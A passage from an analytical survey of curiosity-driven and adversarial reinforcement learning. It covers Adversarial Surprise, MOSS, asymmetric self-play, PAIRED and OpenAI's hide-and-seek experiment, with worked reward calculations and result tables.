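where the sum runs over Control's turn. Explore earns nothing for surprises during its own turn. It receives its whole reward at its last step, for the difficulty of the situation that it hands over.

In practice, Fickinger and colleagues count only the second half of Control's turn, so Control can pass through an unfamiliar place on the way to a familiar one without a penalty. In their grid-based mazes, each turn lasted 32 steps and each policy had two turns per episode. In the Atari games and Doom, Explore had 64 steps and Control had 128. A short turn may not give Control time to recover. When they compared turn lengths in the mazes, 8 to 16 steps worked best.

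Suppose, with invented numbers, that p assigns a probability of 0.5 to the view of an empty room and 0.01 to each view of a room with flashing lights. The surprise is then 0.693 nats in the empty room and 4.605 among the lights. Control's turn has 16 scored steps. If Control reaches the empty room by halfway through its turn, Explore's reward is 16 × 0.693 = 11.1. If Control is still among the lights, the reward is 73.7. These sums hold p fixed, although in practice it would keep updating. In this example, Explore can increase its reward by leaving the agent where escape is difficult, and Control can increase its own by learning to escape.

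### Why noise attracts an entropy seeker

The theory behind the method distinguishes the agent's state, such as the room it is in, from what it observes there. A noisy state can produce many different observations. If every observation can come from only one state, then

H(observations) = E[H(observation | state)] + H(states).

The first term on the right is the average noise in the states the agent visits, and the second is the agent's state entropy. An agent that maximises the entropy of its observations can raise either term, which exposes it to the noisy-TV problem.

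Fickinger and colleagues work out the best compromise for such an agent if it can divide its visits freely. Let hᵢ be the noise in state i. The share of visits to that state is then

exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ).

If one of ten states has 3 nats of noise and the other nine have none, the noisy state gets e³/(e³ + 9) = 20.1/29.1, or about 69% of visits, and each noiseless state gets 3.4%. The table shows why the agent wouldn't earn more reward by visiting all ten states equally often or by always staying in the noisy one.

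| How the agent divides its visits | Noise | State entropy | Total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all ten states | 0.30 | 2.30 | 2.60 |
| Only the noisy state | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 69% to the noisy state, 3.4% to each other state | 2.07 | 1.30 | 3.37 |

The pull grows quickly. At 6 nats of noise, the same state would take 98% of visits.

Fickinger and colleagues use this calculation to represent random network distillation. It is idealised, because the real method's reward can shrink even for noisy images as its network trains on more of them. The effect is in the same direction as in the noisy-television experiments, but any particular agent may not match the exact shares.

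### What the Control policy changes

In Adversarial Surprise, Explore earns reward only for what the agent observes after Control has had time to act. Suppose Control can always reach a silent state, which Fickinger and colleagues call a dark room. If Explore leaves the agent in front of a television, Control moves it away. The noise term then has the same low value whatever Explore does, so Explore can gain only by increasing the variety of states in which Control ends up. In the ten-state example, variety would be greatest, at ln 9 = 2.20 nats, if Control were equally likely to be in each of the nine silent states at the moment of scoring and never in the noisy one.

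The coverage proof establishes this under several assumptions. Each observation must identify its state. From every state, Control must be able to reach a dark room with certainty in exactly T steps, and the agent must be able to return within T steps. Both policies must play the game optimally, which training does not guarantee.

The theorem guarantees that every state lies within T steps of one the agent visits, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the agent visits every state. Control benefits from being in a predictable place, so if one dark room is within reach of everywhere, its best plan is to return there every turn. The theorem still holds even though the agent ends every turn in the same room. In the mazes, a 32-step turn is probably long enough to walk from one room into the next, so the theorem alone guarantees little there.

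The mazes may also break the first assumption, because the agent sees only a small window around itself and two empty corners can look identical. Only experiments can therefore show whether the method works outside the proof's conditions.

### Rooms, games and a locked door

Fickinger and colleagues compared Adversarial Surprise with several methods, including random network distillation, surprise minimisation as in *SMiRL*, and asymmetric self-play, in which one policy sets goals that another must reach. They tested the methods in mazes with four rooms, some empty and others with lights that changed colour at random. Agents trained with Adversarial Surprise visited all four rooms over the course of training, and significantly more rooms per episode than agents trained with these three methods. The lights distracted the agent trained with random network distillation. In asymmetric self-play,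 the goal-setting policy could create random situations that the other policy could not reproduce. The surprise-minimising agent stayed in empty rooms or turned to face a wall.

A scenario from Doom gave a similar result. The agent could move left and right while enemies fired at it. In the first 1,000 training steps, Adversarial Surprise reached every position, random network distillation did not reach either edge, and the surprise minimiser did not reach the right edge.

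The researchers then trained agents in four Atari games without giving them the score, and measured how many points they collected. Adversarial Surprise scored highest in Berzerk, Assault and Space Invaders. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the surprise minimiser did best, since avoiding cars also avoids surprises. Adversarial Surprise also scored highest in Doom. These games suit a method that combines exploration with control, because progress brings new scenes and death causes an abrupt return to the start.

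The choice of runs weakens these comparisons. Fickinger and colleagues ran six random seeds for each method and environment and compared the top three, to measure best-case performance. (The caption to the Atari results mentions five seeds.) If scores follow a bell curve, the best three of six average about 0.7 standard deviations above the true mean, so this selection favours methods whose scores vary more between seeds. For example, a method with a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 30 would appear to score about 116, beating a method with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, which would appear to score about 107.

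The clearest sign of mutual escalation comes from a maze with one noisy room, one dark room and a door between them. The agent started in the noisy room, and Control moved it for the first 32 steps, followed by Explore and then Control again. Control first learned to find the door and enter the dark room. Explore learned to return to the noisy room and stop at the point furthest from the door, so that Control could not escape before scoring began. Control then learned to lock the agent inside the dark room during its first turn. The researchers' plot shows a phase of random movement, then one of going to the dark room, then one of locking the door, with fairly short transitions between them.

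Here each policy adapted in ways that made the other's task harder, and the final behaviour required planning for the opponent's turn. Surprise minimisation alone can produce the first step, as Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge, but an agent has less reason to lock a door that nobody will reopen. However, the sequence was short, and the designers had put the key and the door into the maze. Locking the door may also hinder exploration, because the coverage proof assumes that the agent can get back from a dark room, which an effective lock is meant to prevent.

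Another maze had a switch that stopped the lights from changing. Random network distillation and asymmetric self-play never learned to press it. Adversarial Surprise pressed it about as often as the surprise minimiser, so competition added little by this measure. It pressed the switch more often than the minimiser only when the researchers cleared the memory of past observations after each round instead of after each episode. They suggest that this removed the benefit of returning to familiar places and strengthened the incentive to quieten the current one.

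### One network with two objectives

In *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) object that training through an adversarial game is "known to be challenging", citing work on stabilising GANs. They add that Adversarial Surprise needs two policies that share neither parameters nor data. Their alternative, MOSS, uses one network, which maximises surprise for the first half of each episode and minimises it for the second.

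MOSS measures surprise by how far the agent's latest change of state is from similar ones in a sample of its experience. In the second half, it reverses the sign of this reward. The network also receives a list of random numbers that selects a behaviour, or "skill". These numbers lie between 0 and 1 when the agent seeks surprise and between −1 and 0 when it avoids it, so one network can learn two sets of behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues used the same range for both objectives, performance dropped sharply.

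They tested the methods on a simulated two-legged walker, four-legged robot and robotic arm. Each agent first trained for 2 million steps without a task reward, then for 100,000 steps on one of four tasks per robot. Adversarial Surprise took 4 million steps in the first stage, 2 million for each of its two policies. Each task had 12 runs. The table averages the published scores over each robot's four tasks. For Adversarial Surprise, it gives the better of the two policies. CIC is the single-agent exploration method on which Zhao and colleagues built MOSS.

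| Method | Walker | Four-legged robot | Robotic arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 554 | 648 | 102 |
| Adversarial Surprise | 579 | 420 | 141 |
| CIC | 783 | 524 | 145 |
| MOSS | 791 | 676 | 150 |

Adversarial Surprise no longer beats random network distillation in every environment. It does clearly better on the arm and slightly better on the walker, but much worse on the four-legged robot. These environments respond predictably to the agent's actions, however, so protection from noise helps little in them.

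MOSS has the highest average for every robot, but this doesn't show that the adversarial game caused Adversarial Surprise's weaker results. On the walker, CIC, which has no surprise-minimising half, beat Adversarial Surprise by most of the same margin. Comparing MOSS with CIC gives better evidence about whether combining the objectives helps. When Zhao and colleagues added random disturbances to some of the walker's actions, CIC's performance fell and MOSS's hardly changed. In the Doom scenario with incoming fire, MOSS scored 63,497 against 51,793 for a version of CIC that only minimised surprise, after the researchers dropped the top and bottom tenth of scores.

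An agent can therefore benefit from both seeking and avoiding surprise without a contest between two learners. But MOSS also loses the process that led to the locked door. The agent earns no reward in either half of the episode for failing in the other, so it has no direct incentive to counter in one half what it has learned in the other.

### A contest without a second body

Explore and Control share one body, which limits what we can learn from Adversarial Surprise about curious agents that meet each other. They never act at the same time, and neither can watch the other from outside. Control's statistical model covers the agent's observations but does not separately forecast Explore's behaviour. Explore affects Control through the situation it leaves behind and the observations it adds to their shared memory. The betting modules also belong to a single agent, and they bet on what programs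 will do.

Both systems also build conflict into the rewards. In Adversarial Surprise, Explore and Control receive the same quantity with opposite signs, so they cannot find a routine that keeps both rewards high, as agents with private curiosity rewards could.

Separate bodies would also undermine the coverage argument. Explore could follow Control around and move at random, which would give Control up to ln k nats of surprise per step if Explore had k possible moves and Control could see them all. No room would stay unsurprising while Explore was in it. Control would have to hide or lock Explore out, and it could do either without seeing more of the environment.

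## Asymmetric self-play: one agent sets goals that the other must reach

In Adversarial Surprise, the Control policy can end its turn anywhere it finds predictable. An older scheme also divides one body between two policies, but the first policy sets a specific goal that the second has to reach. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) calls these policies Alice and Bob. Alice takes a series of actions and then chooses a "stop" action. If the environment is reversible, Bob takes over where Alice stopped and has to undo what Alice did. Otherwise, the environment resets to its starting state, and Bob has to reach the state where Alice stopped.

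Alice sets a goal only by carrying it out, so in the repeat version every goal is possible. Neither policy is rewarded for novelty, so Alice still gains by setting a goal at a place Bob has visited many times if Bob is slow to reach it. Researchers have since applied the scheme to language models, a line of work that *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) traces back to this paper.

### How the rewards favour short, hard tasks

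Let t_A be the number of steps Alice takes before stopping and t_B the number Bob needs. The rewards are

R_B = −c · t_B

R_A = c · max(0, t_B − t_A),

where c is a constant that keeps these rewards on the same scale as any extrinsic reward. The two turns together may last at most t_max steps. If Bob runs out of time, t_B counts as t_max − t_A. The table uses t_max = 80 and c = 0.1, the settings from one of the maze experiments, with invented step counts.

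| Task | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy: Bob is as quick as Alice | 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Well matched: Bob succeeds slowly | 5 | 20 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Bob fails at a short task | 5 | 75 | 7.0 | −7.5 |
| Bob fails at a long task | 30 | 50 | 2.0 | −5.0 |
| Bob fails at a very long task | 40 | 40 | 0 | −4.0 |

Alice earns most when Bob fails, but the reward also favors short tasks. When Bob fails, Alice's reward is c · max(0, t_max − 2t_A), so each extra step Alice takes reduces it twice, by adding to Alice's time and by shortening the time left for Bob. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob cannot complete. Once Bob can do that task as quickly as Alice, it earns Alice nothing, and Alice has to look for the next shortest. Repeating this produces a curriculum of increasingly long tasks.

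The formula also limits the escalation. Bob can never use more than t_max − t_A steps, so Alice earns nothing from a task that takes her half the episode or longer, even if Bob cannot do it.

Alice and Bob have little room for tacit collusion. Whenever Alice earns a positive reward, their rewards add up to −c · t_A, so their combined loss would be smallest if Alice stopped at once and left Bob nothing to do. That would be good for Bob, but Alice would earn zero, and she could earn more by setting any task on which Bob is slow.

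### What an optimal pair would have learned

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that if neither policy can gain by changing alone, Bob must know the fastest route between any two states. Alice's reward must be zero, because if it were positive for some task, Bob would be taking longer than Alice and could gain by learning a faster route. Suppose Bob is slower than necessary on some task. Alice cannot be setting that task, or Bob would gain by improving. But then Alice could start setting it, take the fastest route and earn a positive reward, which contradicts the finding that her reward must be zero.

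The argument assumes a finite number of states, actions with fully predictable effects, and policies stored as tables with one entry for each pair of current state and target. The starting states must cover the whole environment, and the environment must allow resets or be perfectly reversible. Episodes must be long enough, since Alice has no reason to set a task that takes half the episode.

Even under these assumptions, the argument describes the pair's behaviour at equilibrium but does not show that training leads there. In practice, learning algorithms change a policy in small steps, so they may never discover a neglected task, and Bob may never practise it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues offer no guarantee for neural networks. David Held and colleagues also suggested that the scheme is inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues reply that this analysis relies on a sudden jump in Bob's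 policy relative to Alice's, which they consider unlikely in practice.

### From a hallway to StarCraft

The simplest test was a hallway of 25 positions, where Bob had to get from one random position to another. Self-play did about as well as a visit-count bonus. When Alice moved at random, Bob learned quickly at first but then fell behind, because she rarely went far and so gave him little practice at long journeys.

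The curriculum is easier to see in a maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door. In the extrinsic task, the agent had to turn on the light, open the door and reach a flag on the other side. One episode in five was self-play without the flag. In one training run that the researchers examined in detail, Alice at first touched no objects, then set tasks involving one, later two, and eventually all three, and her turns grew longer. An Alice that acted at random never used more than one object. Here the tasks did become more complex in response to Bob's learning, although the maze had only three objects to combine.

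Agents trained with self-play learned to reach the flag much sooner than agents trained only on the extrinsic task. But a harder curriculum helps only if it leads towards the skills the task requires. The flag task always started with the light off. When self-play usually started with the light on, the undo version worked well because Alice turned the light off and Bob practised turning it on. In the repeat version, Bob practised turning it off, and performance was poor.

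On a simulated car that must build up speed to leave a valley, self-play performed about as well as two established exploration methods, VIME and SimHash. With self-play, a simulated worm that collected apples and avoided bombs began to earn reward earlier than with those methods, but its final score was similar to its score with SimHash. The most complicated test used the strategy game StarCraft without enemies. The agent had 200 steps to mine minerals, build a barracks and train marines, each worth one point. It learned much faster with self-play than with a visit-count bonus, and its final score was higher.

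These comparisons count only experience on the extrinsic task and leave out the steps spent on self-play. In one version of the worm experiment, self-play supplied three quarters of the steps in every training batch. The results support using self-play where rewarded experience is scarce and simulation takes little compute, but they don't show that self-play reduces the total experience needed.

### OpenAI's robot arm

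In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues trained Bob only on Alice's goals, then tested it on tasks it had never practised. Each policy controlled a simulated robot arm at a table. In the smaller experiments, with one or two blocks, Alice moved the arm for 100 steps, and the final arrangement of the blocks became the goal. Bob started from the original arrangement on its own copy of the table and had to get every block within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its goal position and orientation.

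The researchers added rules to exclude useless goals. If no object had moved, or if one had fallen off the table, the episode ended. They also penalized goals that placed an object outside the space the arm could reach and the camera could see.

| Alice's goal | Alice's reward if Bob succeeds | Alice's reward if Bob fails |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | 6 |
| Valid, but with an object outside the permitted space | −2 | 3 |
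| Invalid | 0 (Bob has no turn) | 0 (Bob has no turn) |

The penalty is mild. Alice still earns more from an out-of-bounds goal that defeats Bob than from a proper goal that Bob reaches.

An episode had up to five goals. After Bob first failed to reach a goal, Bob made no more attempts in that episode, but Alice continued to set goals and each counted as another failure. Alice could earn 30 points from five valid goals if Bob failed at the first, compared with 5 if Bob reached them all.

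This reward takes no account of time, so Alice gains as much from a hopeless goal as from a near miss. Plappert and colleagues also tried a reward based on time, as in the original scheme, and found very similar performance. The fixed length of Alice's turn may limit the difficulty of goals in either case. Bob also had another source of help, because Alice's actions show one way to reach each goal. Whenever Bob failed, the system used those actions as a demonstration and trained Bob to imitate them. Bob's overall training objective was

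L = L_RL + 0.5 · L_imitation,

where the first term is the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective. Bob did not imitate Alice on goals it could already reach, since Alice might have arrived at them by accident and by a poor route. The researchers also limited how far each update could change Bob's policy towards the demonstration.

They then removed one component at a time. Without imitation, Bob failed at every test task. Removing the limit on updates made learning slightly slower and sometimes unstable. Imitating Alice on all goals, including those Bob had reached, made learning to flip blocks noticeably less stable. With one goal per episode instead of five, Bob learned much more slowly.

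With the full method, Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks without training on the test tasks. Plappert and colleagues compared this with several hand-designed curricula that trained directly on those tasks, and the most elaborate still failed to teach lifting or stacking. But the agents trained on these curricula had no demonstrations to imitate, and Bob learned nothing useful without demonstrations either. The experiment therefore supports combining Alice's goals with her demonstrations, but does not show that the goals alone are a better curriculum.

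The researchers also paired versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training. In the two-block environment, later versions of Alice tended to set goals that were harder for a given version of Bob, and later versions of Bob did better against a given version of Alice. This is stronger evidence of mutual escalation than the Pong experiments because it shows each agent's progress separately. Alice also devised unexpected tasks, such as building a tower and steadying it with part of the arm, and Bob learned to copy them.

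A larger version used up to ten objects of varied shapes. One trained policy could complete many new tasks, including setting a table and solving simple puzzles, though its success varied. Capturing rolling balls, building a rainbow from curved pieces and stacking more than three blocks remained difficult.

Bob must start from the same state as Alice, so training needs a simulator that researchers can reset. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024) kept the self-play in simulation and froze the skills Bob learned. They then trained a controller to combine these skills for new tasks and transferred the result to a real robot arm.

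### Goals that teach Bob little

Alice gains most by finding the single hardest task for Bob and setting it every time. In the worm experiment, Alice developed a preferred direction and mostly taught Bob to swim that way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest training several Alices and penalising them for behaving alike. In *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (2019), Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues instead add a term to the goal-setter's training objective that favours a wide spread of goals.

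Early in training, Alice may also be too unskilled to reach anything interesting, which wastes many episodes on simple, repetitive goals. *It Takes Four to Tango* (Du, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) addresses both problems by separating goal-setting from acting. Alice and Bob both try to reach goals proposed by two other networks, one rewarded with Alice's score minus Bob's and the other with the reverse. Both networks also receive a bonus for proposing varied goals. The method stores past goals and updates its estimates of how well Alice and Bob would now do on them. If Bob forgets how to reach a goal that Alice can still reach, the first network can earn reward by proposing it again. This method generalised to new goals better than asymmetric self-play with imitation.

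A task can also be hard only because it is random, as Fickinger and colleagues found when they compared asymmetric self-play with Adversarial Surprise. Suppose a screen in a maze shows one of 1,000 equally likely patterns at each step, and Bob must reproduce the exact scene in which Alice stopped. Even if Bob spends 70 steps in front of the screen, Bob has only about a 7% chance of seeing the right pattern. Alice can therefore earn reward from the screen indefinitely while Bob learns nothing.

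One remedy is to judge Bob only on what an agent can control. For the worm, only its final location mattered. In StarCraft, Bob had to match or exceed Alice's totals of minerals and of each type of unit, but he did not have to reproduce their positions. This works only if researchers know in advance which parts of a scene are noise.

Finally, a goal may be far beyond Bob's reach. In the undo version, Alice can sometimes quickly do something that takes Bob a very long time to reverse, and may then concentrate on that trick. Switching to the repeat version prevents this, and imitation helps Bob with goals that are possible but still too difficult. Racanière and colleagues face a harder problem because their goal-setter sets goals without first reaching them, so some of those goals may be impossible. They therefore train it to favour the kinds of goals that the solver has already reached, intentionally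 or not. A third network, the judge, estimates the solver's current chance of reaching each goal, and the goal-setter learns to produce goals across the range from nearly hopeless to nearly certain.

### PAIRED: rewarding the gap between two learners

Alice can set only goals that lie within an existing environment. PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced, has a network build the environment itself. This environment designer places a start, a goal and up to 50 blocks of wall in a grid. Two learners then try to solve the resulting maze. The protagonist is the one that the researchers want to train, and the antagonist serves as a comparison. If U is a learner's score, the environment designer earns

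U(antagonist) − U(protagonist).

PAIRED rewards the environment designer with an estimate of regret, the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the protagonist's actual score. This guards against impossible tasks. A designer rewarded only for lowering the protagonist's score could wall off the goal, but under PAIRED both learners would then score zero and the designer would receive no reward. The designer also receives no reward for a maze that both learners solve equally well.

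Like Alice's time penalty, the scoring favours the easiest maze that the protagonist fails. A learner that reaches the goal after m of 250 steps scores 1 − 0.9 · m/250. If the protagonist fails, the gap is 0.91 when the antagonist needs 25 steps but only 0.55 when it needs 125. The environment designer should therefore begin with short mazes and make them harder as the protagonist learns.

In the experiments, the mazes grew more complex, and the protagonist learned to solve longer ones than agents trained by two other methods. One method placed everything at random, and the other rewarded the environment designer when the protagonist failed. Dennis and colleagues then tested agents from all three methods in hand-made mazes, with ten trials for each of five training runs.

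| Training method | Success in a labyrinth | Success in a difficult maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Reward for the protagonist's failures | 10% | 0% |
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |

These success rates are modest, but the protagonist had never seen either layout. An opponent built most of the protagonist's training mazes, and its only reason to build anything like these two layouts was that mazes with corridors were hard.

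### How the environment designer and the antagonist can profit

PAIRED relies on the environment designer and the antagonist working as a team. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the team and the protagonist each respond as well as possible to the other, no policy has a lower worst-case regret than the protagonist's. Without coordination, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which may be a low standard. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that the environment designer cannot keep training the protagonist if the antagonist stops improving.

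Dennis and colleagues tried two versions in which no single learner always played the antagonist. This made coordination harder, and the results were worse. The alliance therefore helps the method, but it also lets the team earn reward without teaching the protagonist anything.

PAIRED's environment designer can earn reward from luck alone. To reduce noise, PAIRED rewards it for the gap between the antagonist's *best* attempt and the protagonist's *average*. Suppose both learners have an even chance of solving a maze, a success is worth 1, and each makes four attempts. The antagonist's best score averages 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94 and the protagonist's average is 0.5, so the designer earns 0.44 although the learners are equally skilled. The designer could therefore learn to favour mazes in which success depends on chance.

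Hidden information causes a similar problem. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes T-shaped mazes with a goal on the left or right, where the agent cannot see which. Choosing the correct side earns a reward of 1, and choosing the wrong side earns −1. An agent that guesses averages 0, while one that knew the side would score 1, so the regret stays at 1 however long the agent trains. Like television static, these mazes keep producing reward after there is nothing left to learn. Ordinary mazes in the paper's example have a regret of at most 0.9, so an environment designer that maximises true regret will build T-mazes forever, even if the agent could still improve at ordinary ones.

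In PAIRED, neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can see the goal, but the antagonist could settle on going left while the environment designer kept putting the goal there. Once the protagonist also learned to go left, the antagonist and designer could both switch to the right. The three would then be playing a version of matching pennies, constantly adapting without any increase in complexity.

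Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, first lets training settle on the levels with the highest regret. It then keeps the agent's behaviour fixed in the situations that arise there and trains a new environment designer on the remaining levels. In their experiments, the agent kept improving after learning had stalled under the usual method.

In a car-racing game, the alliance between PAIRED's environment designer and antagonist did defeat the purpose of training. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found that the designer's early tracks exploited the protagonist's weaknesses so heavily that the protagonist never recovered. After 2 million steps, the tracks became much simpler. The antagonist still did well on them and the protagonist still did badly, so the designer had no reason to build anything harder. After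 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive round simple circular tracks, although the antagonist had learned to do so using the same algorithm on the same tracks. This fits the definition of tacit collusion between the designer and the antagonist, at the protagonist's expense.

This could not happen at equilibrium, because the protagonist could gain by copying the antagonist, but training never reached an equilibrium. Mediratta and colleagues explicitly trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, an idea they took from OpenAI's robot experiment. They also added a bonus for varied choices, because the environment designer tended to settle on a narrow range of levels. With such changes, PAIRED matched or outperformed the leading methods in mazes and car racing.

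## Hide-and-seek: escalation without a curiosity reward

PAIRED needs a separate network to build its mazes, but two competitors can also give each other new problems without anyone redesigning their environment or rewarding them for novelty. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) sets out a theory of how this happens, and OpenAI then tried it on a large scale in a hide-and-seek experiment.

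### The problem problem

Leibo and colleagues begin with a one-player game in which the player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places white stones, each player's stones obstruct the other's, and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

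An agent alone in a fixed environment can run out of things to learn. Researchers can keep it learning by building more environments, but this is slow. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem" and propose that agents can pose problems for each other.

The argument separates a strategy, such as attacking from the left, from the skill of carrying it out through a long series of small actions. When one player changes strategy, the other's best response changes too, and learning to carry out that response is a new task. If the second player succeeds, the first player's strategy may stop working, so the first player has a new task as well. Neither has to be curious, because each meets unfamiliar situations when the other changes, even while doing only what seems to earn the most. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

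New problems can also come from inside a group. Suppose fishers share a lake. Each gains by catching more, but together they empty it. A rule against overfishing solves that problem but creates another, because somebody has to pay for enforcing the rule and everyone would prefer somebody else did.

None of this guarantees that the problems get harder. In a game with few strategies, the players are likely to settle into an equilibrium, as in matching pennies, or cycle through the same strategies. The problems are more likely to keep getting harder in games with very many strategies, such as Go and chess, and among learners that remember how to beat earlier opponents. Successful self-play systems therefore usually train against many older versions of themselves as well as the newest. Some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by self-play, rediscovered standard sequences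 known to human experts and later replaced some of them. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people accumulate innovations, while other animals mostly do not, because human culture preserves them for an exceptionally long time. Their paper is a manifesto that uses biology and earlier machine-learning results to make the theory plausible, but it does not test it.

### The rules and the reward

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers into a simulated world with randomly placed walls and rooms, two movable ramps, and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

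Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40%, or 96 steps, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward, so the hiders had time to run or move objects. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider received +1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. If the hiders stayed out of sight for 100 of those steps, each hider scored 100 − 44 = 56 and each seeker −56. Because one visible hider lowered the whole team's reward, teammates had a reason to coordinate. The only other reward was a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area. Agents received nothing for exploring or for touching a box.

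The two teams have opposite rewards, so they cannot settle into a routine that benefits both. They are also more separate than the two paddles in the curiosity version of Pong, because each agent acted on its own observations and memory, although all agents shared one set of network parameters. When Baker and colleagues gave every agent its own parameters, all six stages of the experiment still appeared, but training took more games.

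### Six stages

The table gives the approximate number of games after which each behaviour appeared.

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played | Effect on the other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Seekers chase, hiders run away | From the start | Hiders need something better than running |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million | Seekers can no longer see in |
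| 3. Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million | Walls alone no longer protect hiders |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | 110 million | Seekers lose their way over the walls |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | 380 million | Any unlocked box becomes a threat |
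| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | After 380 million | Seekers have nothing left to ride |

Hiders needed only about 10 million games to learn to counter the seekers' use of ramps, probably because they already knew how to move and lock objects. Box surfing took another 270 million games to appear. A seeker has to bring a box to the locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, grab the box from above and then move, and the early steps earn no reward by themselves.

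Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage and hadn't foreseen surfing. Surfing works because an agent's movement action pushes its body even when it isn't touching the ground, so an agent that holds the box beneath it carries the box along.

This is the clearest mutual escalation among the cases so far. A ramp is of little use to a seeker until there is a fort to enter, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps until seekers use them. The later strategies also build on the earlier ones, since a hider that locks spare boxes still needs a fort. None of this would have been clear from the hiders' reward alone, which rises when they counter the seekers and falls when the seekers counter them. It kept falling even after the hiders had discovered surf defence. Teams of one or two often lacked the time to lock every box. The researchers therefore tracked how far agents moved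 boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, which suggests that they divided the work.

The sequence depended on the scale of training and the design of the world, as well as on simple rules. With the default settings, the agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games, which took 34 hours on a large computing system. The table gives 110 million, perhaps because the two figures mark different points in the transition. With training batches of 16,000 or 8,000 short stretches of play, instead of the default 64,000, the agents never reached ramp defence in the games allotted to them. When the researchers randomised the world less, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes learned only to run away, carrying a box as a shield. Giving each agent its own lock, instead of one for the team, could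 drastically increase the number of games required. The published progression averages three training runs, all in a world with the right materials for forts.

### Curious agents in the same world

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in this world without the game, using only a novelty reward. Most of these agents received a visit-count bonus, and some were rewarded with the prediction error from random network distillation. To make sure that exploring would be rewarded, they started the agents and objects in one quarter of the area. They ran each version three times, trained until behaviour stopped changing, and measured how far agents and boxes moved.

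| Reward | What counts as a new state | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Box positions | 1 | Most movement of both agent and boxes |
| Visit count | Box positions, rotation and speed | 1 | Much less movement, especially of boxes |
| Visit count | Everything the agents observe | 1–3 | Much less movement, especially of boxes |
| Random network distillation | Everything the agents observe | 1–3 | Slightly better than counting the same features |

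When only the boxes' positions counted, the agent learned to find its way around and handled objects consistently, but it did not build anything recognisable. In a blog post on the experiment, OpenAI describes the curious agents as moving objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion", whereas the hiders built shelters.

The choice of features determines the easiest way to reach a new state. Suppose, for illustration, that a box can be in 100 places. An agent that counts only places has to push the box to all 100 to reach every state. If the count also distinguishes eight orientations and five speeds, there are 4,000 states, and the agent can reach 40 of them without moving the box to another place. If the count also includes the agent's own position and heading, the agent can keep finding new states without touching the box.

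Baker and colleagues conclude that count-based exploration in a complicated world requires someone to pick out the interesting features by hand, and that competition does not. The first claim is well supported, but the second needs a qualification. The designers gave the agents no direct reward for using boxes, but they made boxes useful by choosing a game in which blocking a line of sight earns reward and filling the world with objects that block it.

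Movement is also a rough measure of skill. A hider that builds a compact fort and locks it may move its boxes less than an agent that pushes them around constantly. The comparison covers only two kinds of novelty reward, and a learning-progress reward might have done better or worse.

The versions with up to three agents are the most relevant to how curious learners affect each other. Several novelty seekers shared a world full of movable objects, and they moved the boxes less than the single agent that counted only box positions. The researchers changed the number of agents and the list of features together, so this difference doesn't show that the presence of other agents reduced curiosity. Movement totals also don't show whether the agents adapted to each other. Still, the results make it unlikely that putting several curious agents into a rich world is enough to produce fort building.

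### Five transfer tests

Baker and colleagues set five new tasks in the same world to test whether either kind of training had taught the agents something general. They compared agents from hide-and-seek with agents trained on visit counts and agents with no previous training. The agents kept learning during the four tasks that required action. For the fifth, object counting, the researchers froze the agent's policy and trained only a small classifier on its memory.

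| Test | Task | Result for agents from hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Say how many of six boxes went left and how many right after all have disappeared behind walls | Slightly worse than agents trained on visit counts |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both alternatives |
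| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
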